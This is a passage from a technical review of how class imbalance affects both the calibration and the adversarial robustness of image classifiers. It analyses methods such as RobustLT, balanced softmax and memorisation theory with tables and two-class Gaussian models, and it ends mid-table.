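Zhang and colleagues ran several of these methods with the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, averaging over three random draws of the training set. They report accuracy for all classes and for the eight smallest. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps:

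| Method | Natural, all (%) | Robust, all (%) | Natural, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, 2 largest (%) | Correct answers overturned, 8 smallest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.0 | 25.2 | 40.5 | 10.9 | 82 | 73 |
| REAT | 64.9 | 26.3 | 57.4 | 14.3 | 74 | 75 |
| RoBal | 69.4 | 29.0 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 71 | 71 |
| TAET | 57.9 | 27.8 | 51.9 | 20.3 | 58 | 61 |
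| AT-BSL with augmentation | 75.1 | 34.9 | 70.6 | 26.4 | 69 | 63 |

Every method raised robust accuracy on the smaller classes and lowered it on the two largest. With REAT, RoBal and AT-BSL, natural accuracy on the two largest classes stayed between 93% and 95%, but robust accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points. The attack overturned about 12% of the correct answers on these classes before correction and 22% to 26% afterwards. This is the expected effect of removing an offset that had kept head images far from the boundary. TAET also lowered natural accuracy on the two largest classes, to about 82%.

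For the smaller classes, REAT and RoBal mainly increased the number of correct answers. Attacks overturned 75% of correct answers with REAT and 71% with RoBal, close to the 73% with plain adversarial training. The share was lower with TAET (61%) and AT-BSL (63%), but TAET had fewer correct answers before the attack, and AT-BSL's result includes the effect of augmentation.

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, partly because PGD overstates RoBal's robustness. Under AutoAttack at an imbalance ratio of 50, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 26.2% for adversarial training, 27.1% for REAT, 27.9% for TAET, 28.9% for RoBal and 34.6% for AT-BSL with augmentation. RoBal still scored higher than REAT, but Li and colleagues found the reverse.

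Training settings explain much of the disagreement. When Yue and colleagues retrained RoBal and REAT on a ResNet-18 with settings like those of AT-BSL, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.3% for RoBal, 31.8% for REAT and 31.8% for AT-BSL without augmentation. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

They also gave other methods the same augmentation. With AutoAugment and a wide ResNet, plain adversarial training reached 31.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, RoBal 31.9%, REAT 35.7% and AT-BSL 37.2%. Plain adversarial training nearly matched RoBal's robustness, although RoBal's natural accuracy was still 10 points higher. The RoBal runs seem to have kept its original settings, which probably lowered its results. On the smaller ResNet-18, augmentation barely changed the robustness of plain adversarial training (25.8% before, 25.9% after) but added 2.5 points to that of AT-BSL.

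### What happens to confidence

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues report a calibration error, and the comparison by Zhang and colleagues lists only natural and robust accuracy. How these corrections affect the confidence of adversarially trained networks can therefore only be inferred.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the head classes were the ones that lost robustness. If removing the offset also made "head" answers less confident, as expected, then lower confidence went with greater vulnerability. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the changes in robustness but not in confidence, and retraining with a new loss can alter the logits in other ways.

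Normally trained networks still have a large calibration error after the offset is removed, as described earlier. A correction can therefore improve the balance between classes but leave the network overconfident overall.

Correction can also create overconfidence if the classifier is then used on data as imbalanced as the original training data. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 10,100 people, and a scan shows a shadow in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people learns that someone with the shadow has a 90% probability of being sick. In the population, 90 sick people and 1,000 healthy people have the shadow, so the correct probability is 90/1,090, or about 8%. A well-trained classifier would have given the correct figure without resampling.

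A corrected network used on imbalanced data is overconfident when it answers "tail", just as the class offset makes an uncorrected network overconfident when it answers "head" on balanced data. Both errors occur because the class proportions built into the probabilities differ from those in the data. Resampling, balanced softmax and subtracting the offset all build in equal proportions, so they all carry the first risk, which experiments with a balanced test set cannot reveal.

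If the class proportions in use are known, one can put them back. Let $\rho_i$ be the share of class $i$ in the data on which the network will be used. For logits without an offset, the correct probabilities are

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\rho_i \exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \rho_j \exp(z_j)}$$

In the medical example, the balanced odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 100, which gives 8% again. The formula corrects only for class proportions, so the corrected probabilities will still be wrong if resampling has led the network to memorise a few images of a rare class, because memorisation also makes its logits too extreme.

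A system can also use one set of class proportions to choose its answer and another to report its confidence. A hospital that wants to miss few cases of a rare disease might flag every patient whose scan shows a shadow, yet report an 8% probability of disease for each. The flags reflect the harm of missing a case, while the reported probability still matches how often such patients are sick.

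## Whether one shifted boundary explains both problems

Subtracting the class offset moves the decision boundary, changes the network's confidence and alters which classes an attack can reach. A single misplaced boundary might therefore cause both overconfidence and vulnerability on long-tailed data. Zhang and colleagues come closest to arguing this when they claim that perturbations of suitable size "can simultaneously address both adversarial vulnerability and class imbalance". They support the claim with proofs for a two-class model and apply the idea to images with their training method, RobustLT.

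### A model in which one number decides which class does worse

The model has a head class labelled $+1$ and a tail class labelled $-1$, and the head class is $K$ times as common. Each example consists of normally distributed features with variance $\sigma^2$. Some features are *robust*, with mean $\mu_1$ for the head class and $-\mu_1$ for the tail class. The others are *non-robust*, with smaller means of $\pm\mu_2$. The attack size $\epsilon$ lies between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$, so an attacker can flip the sign of a non-robust feature's mean but not a robust feature's. The one-feature Gaussian model of Cho and colleagues is the special case with a single robust feature.

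The classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Its weights $w$ are non-negative and have a total length of one, and a positive bias $b$ favours the head class. If $M$ is the average score $w \cdot x$ of the head class, the errors on class $y$ are

$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-yb - M}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{attacked} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-yb - M + \epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

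where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights. The two classes differ only in the term $yb$. If $b$ is positive, the tail class has the higher error both on clean and on attacked inputs, and if $b$ is zero the classes are equal on both. This is Zhang and colleagues' lemma. They call $b$ an indicator of overconfidence, by which they mean the class risk gap.

The lemma requires both classes to be equally spread out. Suppose a single feature has mean $1.5$ and standard deviation 1 for the head class, and mean $-1.5$ and standard deviation 2 for the tail class. A threshold at 0.5 is one standard deviation from each mean, so both classes have a clean error of 0.16. An attack of size 0.5 raises the head error to 0.31 and the tail error to 0.23, so the same threshold no longer equalises the two errors.

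Trained networks can depart from the lemma in a similar way. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, Cho and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with REAT, which reweights the attacks used in training. The network's accuracy on clean images was 69.5% for the smallest class, slightly above the 68.3% average over all classes. Under PGD, its accuracy was 29.1% for the smallest class and 36.0% overall. In the model, a single bias cannot put a class at a clear disadvantage under attack while leaving it with none on clean images.

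### Larger perturbations for the tail class

RobustLT uses the perturbations in adversarial training to move the boundary. If the training attack moves tail examples further than head examples, the classifier has to leave more room around the tail class. This pushes the boundary back towards the head class and can cancel the effect of the class frequencies.

Let $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ be the training perturbation sizes for the head and tail classes, and let $A = M/\|w\|_1$ be the weighted average of the feature means. At the best boundary, moving it slightly in either direction must create as many errors in one class as it removes in the other, after counting the head class $K$ times. Setting $b = 0$ in this condition gives

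$$(A - \epsilon_h)^2 - (A - \epsilon_t)^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2 \log K}{\|w\|_1^2}$$

For example, if 16 equally weighted robust features have means of $\pm 1.5$ and a variance of 1, and the head perturbation is 0.5, the tail perturbation that balances the classes is 0.66 at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 0.85 at 100.

From this condition Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the difference between the two sizes:

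$$\epsilon_t - \epsilon_h \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{\log K}}{\|w\|_1}$$

They then treat the difference itself as proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$, but in the example, going from a ratio of 10 to 100 raises $\sqrt{\log K}$ by only 41% while more than doubling the difference, from 0.16 to 0.35. They acknowledge that the square root depends on their simplified model and say the useful conclusion is that rarer classes need larger perturbations. The shape of the data matters too. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, found that class imbalance affects the gap between classes in a fundamentally different way when the data come from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

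The balancing condition also has a solution only if the classes barely overlap. Since $\epsilon_h$ can't be negative, the balanced boundary must lie at least $\sqrt{2\log K}$ standard deviations from the mean of each class. At a ratio of $K = 100$ this is 3.03 standard deviations, so a balanced classifier would misclassify at most 0.12% of clean examples. With one feature and means of $\pm 1.5$, no pair of perturbation sizes balances the classes once the ratio exceeds about 3. Zhang and colleagues' combined theorem also requires $\epsilon_h$ to exceed $\mu_2$, which makes the condition stricter. They assert that suitable sizes exist but do not show that the condition holds. Their adversarially trained networks misclassified half of the clean test images at a ratio of 100, so the theorem describes a much easier problem than the experiments did.

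### The method and its gains

For many classes, Zhang and colleagues compare each class with the largest. If $K_i$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of class $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the training data, the perturbation size for class $i$ is

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon \left( 1 - \alpha + \alpha \, \frac{\sqrt{\log K_i}}{\sum_j \pi_j \sqrt{\log K_j}} \right)$$

The denominator keeps the average size over the training images at $\epsilon$, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the sizes differ. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting used for CIFAR-10-LT, and an imbalance ratio of 100, the training limit is 5.6/255 for the largest class, 8.3/255 for the second largest and 13.8/255 for the smallest. At test time the attacker has the usual limit of 8/255 for every class.

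RobustLT also includes a warm-up that does not depend on class frequencies. All perturbations start at zero and, in most of the CIFAR-10-LT runs, reach full size only after 80% of training. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a separate bound on the final error under attack. The bound grows when the adversarial examples change a lot from one update to the next.

RobustLT can be added to any method of adversarial training. These are the results on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100 under PGD, without and with RobustLT. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies:

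| Base method | Natural, all (%) | Natural, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, all (%) | Robust, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, 2 largest (%) | Correct answers overturned, 8 smallest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.0 → 53.1 | 40.5 → 42.1 | 25.2 → 27.2 | 10.9 → 13.7 | 82 → 81 | 73 → 67 |
| REAT | 64.9 → 67.7 | 57.4 → 61.4 | 26.3 → 30.6 | 14.3 → 21.2 | 74 → 68 | 75 → 65 |
| RoBal | 69.4 → 68.7 | 63.2 → 63.1 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 18.5 → 26.9 | 71 → 65 | 71 → 57 |
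| TAET | 57.9 → 62.0 | 51.9 → 57.1 | 27.8 → 30.6 | 20.3 → 24.5 | 58 → 55 | 61 → 57 |
| AT-BSL with augmentation | 75.1 → 73.5 | 70.6 → 68.9 | 34.9 → 39.3 | 26.4 → 32.3 | 69 → 67 | 63 → 53 |

Robust accuracy on the smaller classes rose with every method, and the attack overturned a smaller share of the correct answers on those classes. AT-BSL, which combines adversarial training with balanced softmax, gained 5.9 points on them but lost 1.5 points of natural accuracy overall. The gains are somewhat smaller under stronger attacks. At a ratio of 50, RobustLT raised AT-BSL's overall accuracy by 4.1 points under PGD and by 2.9 points under AutoAttack.

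In the model, the gaps in risk between classes shrink together on clean and attacked inputs, but in these experiments they often did not. With plain adversarial training, the accuracy gap between the two largest and eight smallest classes fell from 72 to 67 points under attack but rose from 53 to 55 points on clean images. With AT-BSL, it fell from 43 to 35 points under attack and rose from 22 to 23 points on clean images. The small rises could be due to chance, but neither clean gap shrank as the model predicts.

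The gain also depended on the type of network. At a ratio of 50, RobustLT raised AT-BSL's robust accuracy on the smaller classes by 7.4 points for a wide ResNet, but by only 1.0 point for a ResNet-18 and 0.7 points for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The class frequencies were the same in all three, so an offset that depends on frequency alone can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method suits large models better.

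### Do the gains come from moving the boundary?

Moving a boundary towards the head classes helps the tail at the head's expense. A comparison by Zhao and colleagues makes it possible to look for this pattern. They added several methods to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT, and the figures for the two largest classes below are again calculated from theirs:

| Added method | Natural, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, 2 largest (%) |
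|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 13.2 | 78.6 |
| UDR | 47.7 | 16.9 | 80.8 |
| CFA | 47.2 | 16.3 | 83.6 |
| RobustLT | 46.8 | 18.6 | 80.0 |
| DAFA | 56.9 | 21.3 | 67.5 |

DAFA, another method that treats classes differently, raised natural and robust accuracy on the smaller classes but lowered robust accuracy by 11 points on the two largest, which is the trade-off expected from a shifted boundary. RobustLT left natural accuracy on the smaller classes almost unchanged and slightly raised robust accuracy on the largest ones, which a shifted boundary alone would not do.

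Results from two of the other methods raise further doubts. UDR works on the data distribution as a whole and doesn't set perturbation sizes by class, yet its gain on the smaller classes was more than two thirds as large as RobustLT's. CFA sets the size for class $i$ to $(\lambda + a_i)\,\epsilon$, where $a_i$ is the class's current robust accuracy and $\lambda$ is a constant. It therefore gives larger perturbations to classes that are already robust, which on long-tailed data are mostly the head classes. CFA also helped the smaller classes, even though this rule is the opposite of RobustLT's. CFA changes other parts of training too, so its perturbation sizes may not have caused the improvement, but the result still shows that better tail robustness is weak evidence for the theory behind RobustLT.

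Part of RobustLT's gain may come from the warm-up. Zhang and colleagues report that the warm-up and the class-dependent sizes both contribute, but that without the warm-up, the class-dependent sizes do not always raise both natural and robust accuracy. On balanced data, much shorter warm-ups have had little effect.

Zhao and colleagues also object that RobustLT sets each class's perturbation size regardless of which classes the network mistakes it for. Their own method, CGRm, starts from RobustLT's sizes and adds a penalty for specific pairs, such as a tail class and the head class the network most often mistakes it for. CGRm raised robust accuracy on the smaller classes to 27.9% and natural accuracy to 68.2%. It also corrects for class frequencies, so the pairwise penalty accounts for only part of the improvement.

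### Can every class become more robust at once?

Zhang and colleagues state in their first theorem about the two-class model that training with perturbations between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$ never raises either class's error under attack from one update to the next. They argue that the classifier gradually shifts weight from non-robust to robust features, which benefits both classes.

The last step of the proof leaves out the change in $b$. Let $G$ be the increase in the average attacked score that comes from better weights, and $\Delta b$ the change in bias. The attacked error of class $y$ changes from $\Phi(Z)$ to

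$$\Phi\!\left(Z - \frac{G + y\,\Delta b}{\sigma}\right)$$

The proof includes $G$ but omits $y\,\Delta b$, which has opposite signs for the two classes. Both errors fall only if $G$ is larger than the change in bias. Otherwise, the error falls for one class and rises for the other.

The one-feature Gaussian model seems to be a counterexample. It has no non-robust feature to discard, so $G$ is zero. At an imbalance ratio of 100, if training moves from the classifier with the fewest clean errors to the one with the fewest attacked errors, $b$ rises from 1.54 to 2.30 and the tail's attacked error from 0.70 to 0.90. Adding a nearly uninformative non-robust feature would barely change these figures.

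If RobustLT has already brought $b$ to zero and keeps it there, the missing term disappears and the claim can hold for both classes. But lowering $b$ to zero makes the head class less robust unless the better weights make up for it.

### A calibrated classifier with a large class gap

Even a correct proof would not connect vulnerability to overconfidence in the usual sense, because the model's classifier gives no probabilities to calibrate. One could turn its score into a probability for the head class with

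$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s\,(w \cdot x + b))}$$

but the scale $s$ is arbitrary. It works like a temperature, so the same class risk gap can occur with overconfident or underconfident probabilities. The experiments don't fill this gap, because Zhang and colleagues measured no calibration error.

The two quantities can also come apart completely. In the one-feature model with means of $\pm\eta$ and a variance of 1, the true probability that an example with value $x$ belongs to the head class is

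$$P(\text{head} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(2\eta x + \log K))}$$

when examples come in the training proportions. A classifier that outputs this probability, the Bayes classifier, is perfectly calibrated on such data by definition. It includes the offset $\log K$. With $\eta = 1.5$ and $K = 100$, its clean error is 0.51 on the tail class and 0.001 on the head class. By Zhang and colleagues' definition this classifier is severely overconfident, although every probability it gives is correct.

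Its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) notes that the Bayes classifier for two such classes becomes more accurate as their frequencies become more unequal. Here its overall error falls from 6.7% when the classes are equally frequent to 0.6% at a frequency ratio of 100, while the class risk gap grows from zero to 0.51.

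On balanced data the same classifier is miscalibrated. Its "head" answers have an average confidence of about 0.94 but an accuracy of 0.66, while its "tail" answers have an average confidence of about 0.83 but are almost always right. The class risk gap is 0.51 on both kinds of data, because error rates within a class don't depend on how common the class is. The offset can therefore cause both a calibration error and a class risk gap, but the calibration error appears only when the class proportions change between training and use.

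### What remains without the offset

If one shifted boundary explained both problems, removing the shift should remove both. In the Gaussian model, leaving $\log K$ out of the formula removes the shift exactly, moving the threshold from $-1.54$ to zero. The table gives the Bayes classifier's errors before and after this change, for an attack of size $\epsilon = 0.5$. Average boundary error weights the two classes equally.

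| | Tail, clean | Head, clean | Tail, attacked | Head, attacked | Average boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the offset | 0.514 | 0.001 | 0.704 | 0.006 | 0.097 |
| Without the offset | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.092 |

Removing the offset makes the classifier perfectly calibrated on balanced data and closes the gap in risk between the classes on both clean and attacked inputs. The average attacked error falls from 0.35 to 0.16, but nearly all of that drop is in clean error, and average boundary error hardly changes. The share of correct answers that the attack overturns falls from 39% to 10% on the tail class and rises from 0.4% to 10% on the head class. In this example, the offset therefore explains the whole difference between the classes but very little of the average boundary error.

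How much boundary error the offset explains depends on how far the classes overlap. With four features instead of one and everything else unchanged, removing the offset cuts the average boundary error by more than half, from 0.049 to 0.021. The corrected classifier still has some boundary error with either number of features, even though it is perfectly calibrated on balanced clean data.

These examples contain only robust features. Adding non-robust ones shows how vulnerable a classifier can be without any imbalance. Hu and colleagues give an example with 4 robust features whose means are $\pm 1$, 48 non-robust features whose means are $\pm 0.5$, and an attack of size 0.75. They calculate clean errors for a larger class 7.4 times as common as the smaller one. The attacked errors and the rows for equal classes below follow from the same formulas:

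| Classes | Training | Smaller class, clean | Larger class, clean | Smaller class, attacked | Larger class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Normal | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Equal | Adversarial | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 7.4 to 1 | Normal | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 7.4 to 1 | Adversarial | 0.50 | <0.001 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

With classes of equal size and normal training, there is no offset, the clean error is close to zero, and the Bayes probabilities are perfectly calibrated on clean data. The attack still succeeds on 89% of examples, because the classifier relies on 48 features that the attacker can reverse. Imbalance makes the attack's success rate differ by 9 points between the two classes but leaves the average at 89%.

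Imbalance matters much more after adversarial training. Hu and colleagues split the effect of adversarial training on clean error into two parts. First, the classifier stops using non-robust features, which lowers accuracy somewhat on both classes. Second, because the classifier has less evidence left, the same imbalance moves the boundary further, as in the one-feature model. In this example, adversarial training cuts the larger class's attacked error from 0.84 to 0.01 but leaves the smaller class's at 0.93, and it raises the smaller class's clean error from almost zero to 0.50. Balancing the boundary would then bring both attacked errors to 0.31. The model therefore gives good reason to correct the boundary shift, as RobustLT tries to do, but the remaining error of 0.31 has another source.

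In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) also found that the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy grows with class imbalance. They derived the best possible robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes, so poor training doesn't explain the tradeoff they found.

The Bayes and robust classifiers in these calculations are derived from the exact class distributions, whereas a real network may have only 50 training images of its rarest class. *Posterior Mismatch Matters* bases its explanation on how a network learns from such limited data. Ordinary labels give the true class a probability of one even when an image is ambiguous. According to the paper's abstract, this biases the network's estimate of class frequencies and widens the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones, with the worst-performing classes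 affected most. The paper proposes replacing the labels with learned probabilities and training for flatter minima. Its explanation involves both the labels that encourage overconfidence and the loss of robustness on new images, neither of which appears in the two-class model behind RobustLT.

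## Whether scarce examples explain both problems

The two-class models assume a classifier built from the exact distribution of each class. A network with only 50 images of its rarest class has to estimate most of that class's distribution, and this shortage could by itself make the network both overconfident and easy to attack. Three features of trained networks might connect the shortage to both problems. Networks memorise rare images, they give frequent classes longer weight vectors, and their training can end at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply.

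### Memorising rare images

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a network memorises the label of training image $i$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

where "correct" means reproducing the label in the training set, even if that label is wrong. A value near one means that the network could not have worked out the label from the other images. On average, the value equals the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. Yuan's network for CIFAR-100-LT, for example, was right on 66.7% of new images from the large classes and 10.8% from the small ones. If it got nearly all its training images right, as deep networks usually do, its average memorisation value was about 0.3 for the large classes and 0.9 for the small ones.

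Feldman argues that memorising is often a learner's best option. In his model each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in foliage, and many subpopulations appear only once in the training set. An image that appears alone may come from a subpopulation so rare that its label is almost useless, or from one common enough to turn up again. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to memorise both kinds of image. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training images and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the images are then the only ones from their subpopulations, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later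 experiments on images and text supported the theory.

Rare subpopulations also exist within classes of equal size, so memorisation could help explain why networks trained on balanced data are also overconfident and easy to attack. The class offset cannot explain this. On long-tailed data, memorisation should be worst in the tail.

Calibration suffers because cross-entropy keeps pushing the network's confidence on memorised images towards one. If a network is about 100% accurate and 100% confident on its training images, its overconfidence on new images is the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence. The cross-entropy network that Sanchez Aimar and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100-LT was 39% accurate and about 71% confident. Relative to 100%, its accuracy fell by 61 points and its confidence by only about 29, which leaves the 32 points of calibration error. However, some of the drop in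 accuracy comes from the change in class proportions between training and testing.

Memorisation and the class offset would cause opposite errors when a network predicts a tail class. The offset makes tail predictions underconfident on a balanced test set. But a network that learned a tail class from accidental details of five photographs, such as their backgrounds, would make overconfident tail predictions when those details appeared in other images. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each predicted class would show which effect is larger.

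The proposed explanation for poor robustness is that the network assigns only a thin region around each memorised image to the rare class. In many dimensions, most of such a region lies near its edge. If images spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the share within a tenth of the radius from the surface is $1 - 0.9^d$, which is 65% for 10 dimensions and 99.997% for 100. Almost every correctly classified image would then be close to the boundary. The same holds for a head class, but its region is larger, so a tenth of the radius is a longer distance.

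This idea is hard to reconcile with Feldman's theory, in which memorising an image improves accuracy only if it changes the network's answers on other images from the same subpopulation. He calls this coupling, and it requires a region wide enough to include those other images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, says that networks probably memorise all samples from the tail, but that only some of these noticeably affect predictions on test data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of features. Neither Feldman's theory nor his definition of memorisation determines how wide the regions are, so this has to be tested empirically.

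### From mislabelled images to rare ones

The best-developed link between memorisation and attacks concerns wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that a classifier can be very accurate on clean data and still fail under attack because it reproduces a few label errors. Suppose that the data form $k$ equally common clusters, each containing a single class, and that a share $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every cluster contains a mislabelled training example once the number of examples $m$ satisfies

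$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta} \log \frac{k}{\delta}$$

An attacker who can move an example across the whole width of a cluster can place it exactly on a mislabelled training point, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. With 10 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 5,300 training examples give a 95% chance that every cluster contains such a point. The classifier's accuracy on clean data can still be perfect, because new examples almost never land exactly on those points.

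In their experiments on MNIST, networks that fitted every training label made more errors under attack as the share of wrong labels rose. They also found mislabelled images in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised label errors alone would make them, and that removing the wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust. The features a network learns also matter. For example, training on more finely divided classes raised robust accuracy.

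The proof does not carry over directly to correctly labelled rare images. If a photograph of an unusual cat lies among photographs of dogs, a network that fits it creates a small "cat" region around it, and an attacker can perturb nearby dog images into that region. This harms the surrounding class, which on long-tailed data would usually be a head class. Yet adversarially trained networks withstand attacks best on head classes. The thin-region argument about rare classes therefore needs separate evidence, such as measurements of how the input margin of a correctly classified tail image depends on its distance from the nearest training image.

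Even memorising wrong labels does not have to make a classifier vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extend the theorem to data without clusters, but the number of training examples it requires grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the data. For MNIST images and perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel, they estimate that the theorem needs more than $10^{784}$ examples, whereas experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also construct a case in which a classifier reproduces every wrong label among $1.01^d$ examples in $d$ dimensions and still resists attack almost everywhere. For $d = 3{,}072$, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR image, that is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ examples. With so many dimensions, the classifier can confine each wrongly labelled example to a tiny region that an attacker can seldom reach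 from a typical image. Real networks evidently don't do this, so their vulnerability must depend partly on how they fit such examples.

Results for linear models also depend on how the model fits its data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows that when a linear model has more parameters than training examples, the exact fit with the smallest weights is vulnerable to attack even if the true function is robust. By contrast, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) shows that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error, with or without an attack, if the perturbations are moderate.

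Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling errors harm robustness less than the same share of random errors. Feldman observes that the mislabelled examples in most benchmark datasets are relatively atypical, so human errors probably resemble correctly labelled rare images more than random errors do. Experiments with random errors may therefore overstate the harm from memorising rare images.

A further objection is that adversarial training limits memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks failed to fit some mislabelled training images and some correctly labelled but atypical ones. A network cannot easily distinguish a rare dog from a cat mislabelled as a dog. More generally, *SoK* states that useful training examples from rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones.

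Such a network will misclassify many rare images even without an attack, which fits the low natural accuracy on tail classes after adversarial training. But this problem comes from memorising too little, whereas the overconfidence of normally trained networks would come from memorising too much. Nearly all the calibration errors on long-tailed data were measured on normally trained networks, and nearly all the class-by-class robust accuracies on adversarially trained ones. Scarce examples could explain both sets of results, but memorisation would then not be a single mechanism behind them. The distinction isn't complete, since adversarially trained networks also overfit if trained for long enough.

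### Longer weight vectors for frequent classes

Zhong and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of frequent classes to their longer weight vectors in the last layer. Lengthening all the weight vectors by the same factor raises confidence without moving the decision boundary, but lengthening only some of them moves it.

Suppose the weight vectors of a head class and a tail class are at right angles, and an image's features are a unit vector between them. A clear tail image lies 20 degrees from the tail vector, and an ambiguous one lies 40 degrees away. The table gives the network's predictions and confidences for different weight lengths, along with the clear image's distance from the decision boundary. This distance is in feature space, so the input margin also depends on how fast the features change with the pixels.

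| Weight lengths (head, tail) | Clear tail image | Its distance from the boundary | Ambiguous tail image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | "tail", 0.92 | 0.42 | "tail", 0.62 |
| 8, 8 | "tail", 0.99 | 0.42 | "tail", 0.73 |
| 8, 4 | "tail", 0.74 | 0.11 | "head", 0.89 |

Doubling the length of only the head vector turns the boundary towards the tail class, increasing its angle from the head vector from 45 to 63 degrees. The ambiguous image becomes a confident error, and the clear image's distance from the boundary falls by almost three quarters. Unequal weight lengths can therefore cause both confident mistakes on tail images and fragile correct answers, much as the class offset does. However, the fragile answers also become less confident, so this mechanism can't explain a tail answer that is both overconfident and easy to attack.

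The best test of how unequal class scales affect calibration is LWS, the two-stage method that keeps the network's weight vectors and learns one scale factor for each. Zhong and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet-LT and measured 45.7% accuracy and an ECE of 13.7% with plain cross-entropy. With LWS, accuracy rose to 51.2% and the ECE fell to 4.9%, so changing only the class scales removed nearly two thirds of the calibration error. If both networks were overconfident throughout, most of this improvement came from higher accuracy, because average confidence fell by only about 3 points, from 59% to 56%. On CIFAR-100-LT, LWS left the network strongly overconfident, so unequal scales can't be the main cause there.

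Mixup gives weaker evidence. When Zhong and colleagues used it in the first training stage on ImageNet-LT, the weight vectors of tail classes grew longer and those of head classes shorter. The ECE fell from 9.0% to 5.6% with cRT, which relearns the last layer, and from 4.9% to 2.2% with LWS. But mixup also blends the labels, which lowers confidence regardless of the weight vectors' lengths.

Equalising weight lengths appears to have little effect on robustness. Wu and colleagues did this in an adversarially trained network and gained 10 points of natural accuracy but less than 2 under AutoAttack. Yue and colleagues replaced the last layer with a cosine classifier, which ignores weight length, and robust accuracy fell. With a wide ResNet, it fell from 30.2% to 29.2% on CIFAR-10-LT and from 17.8% to 15.1% on CIFAR-100-LT. These networks already corrected for class frequencies with balanced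 softmax, and the cosine version also had a fixed scale and an extra margin. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate weight length, but it provides no evidence that unequal lengths are a major source of vulnerability.

### Sharp minima

For a single image, changing the pixels can have the same effect as changing the weights. If the first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$, then

$$W(x + \delta) = \left( W + \frac{W\delta\, x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2} \right) x$$

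so a perturbation $\delta$ acts like a change to $W$. A network that tolerates every small change to its weights on a given image therefore also tolerates small perturbations of that image.

However, flatness usually refers to the average loss over the training set, while an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image. The rarest classes contribute so little to this average that a minimum can be flat overall and still be sharp for them. If scarcity causes sharpness, tail classes should gain the most from training aimed at flat minima.

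Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a form of adversarial training that searches for such minima. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on attacked images, then computes the update from the shifted weights. Yue and colleagues found that AWP raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT from 25.8% to 29.5%, while natural accuracy stayed at 49%. The share of correct answers that the attack overturned fell from 48% to 40%. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.6% to 18.6%.

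Zhang and colleagues report enough detail to compare head and tail classes. Their figures are for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT under PGD, and the last column is calculated from their averages:

| Imbalance ratio | Training | Natural, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, 8 smallest (%) | Robust, 2 largest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
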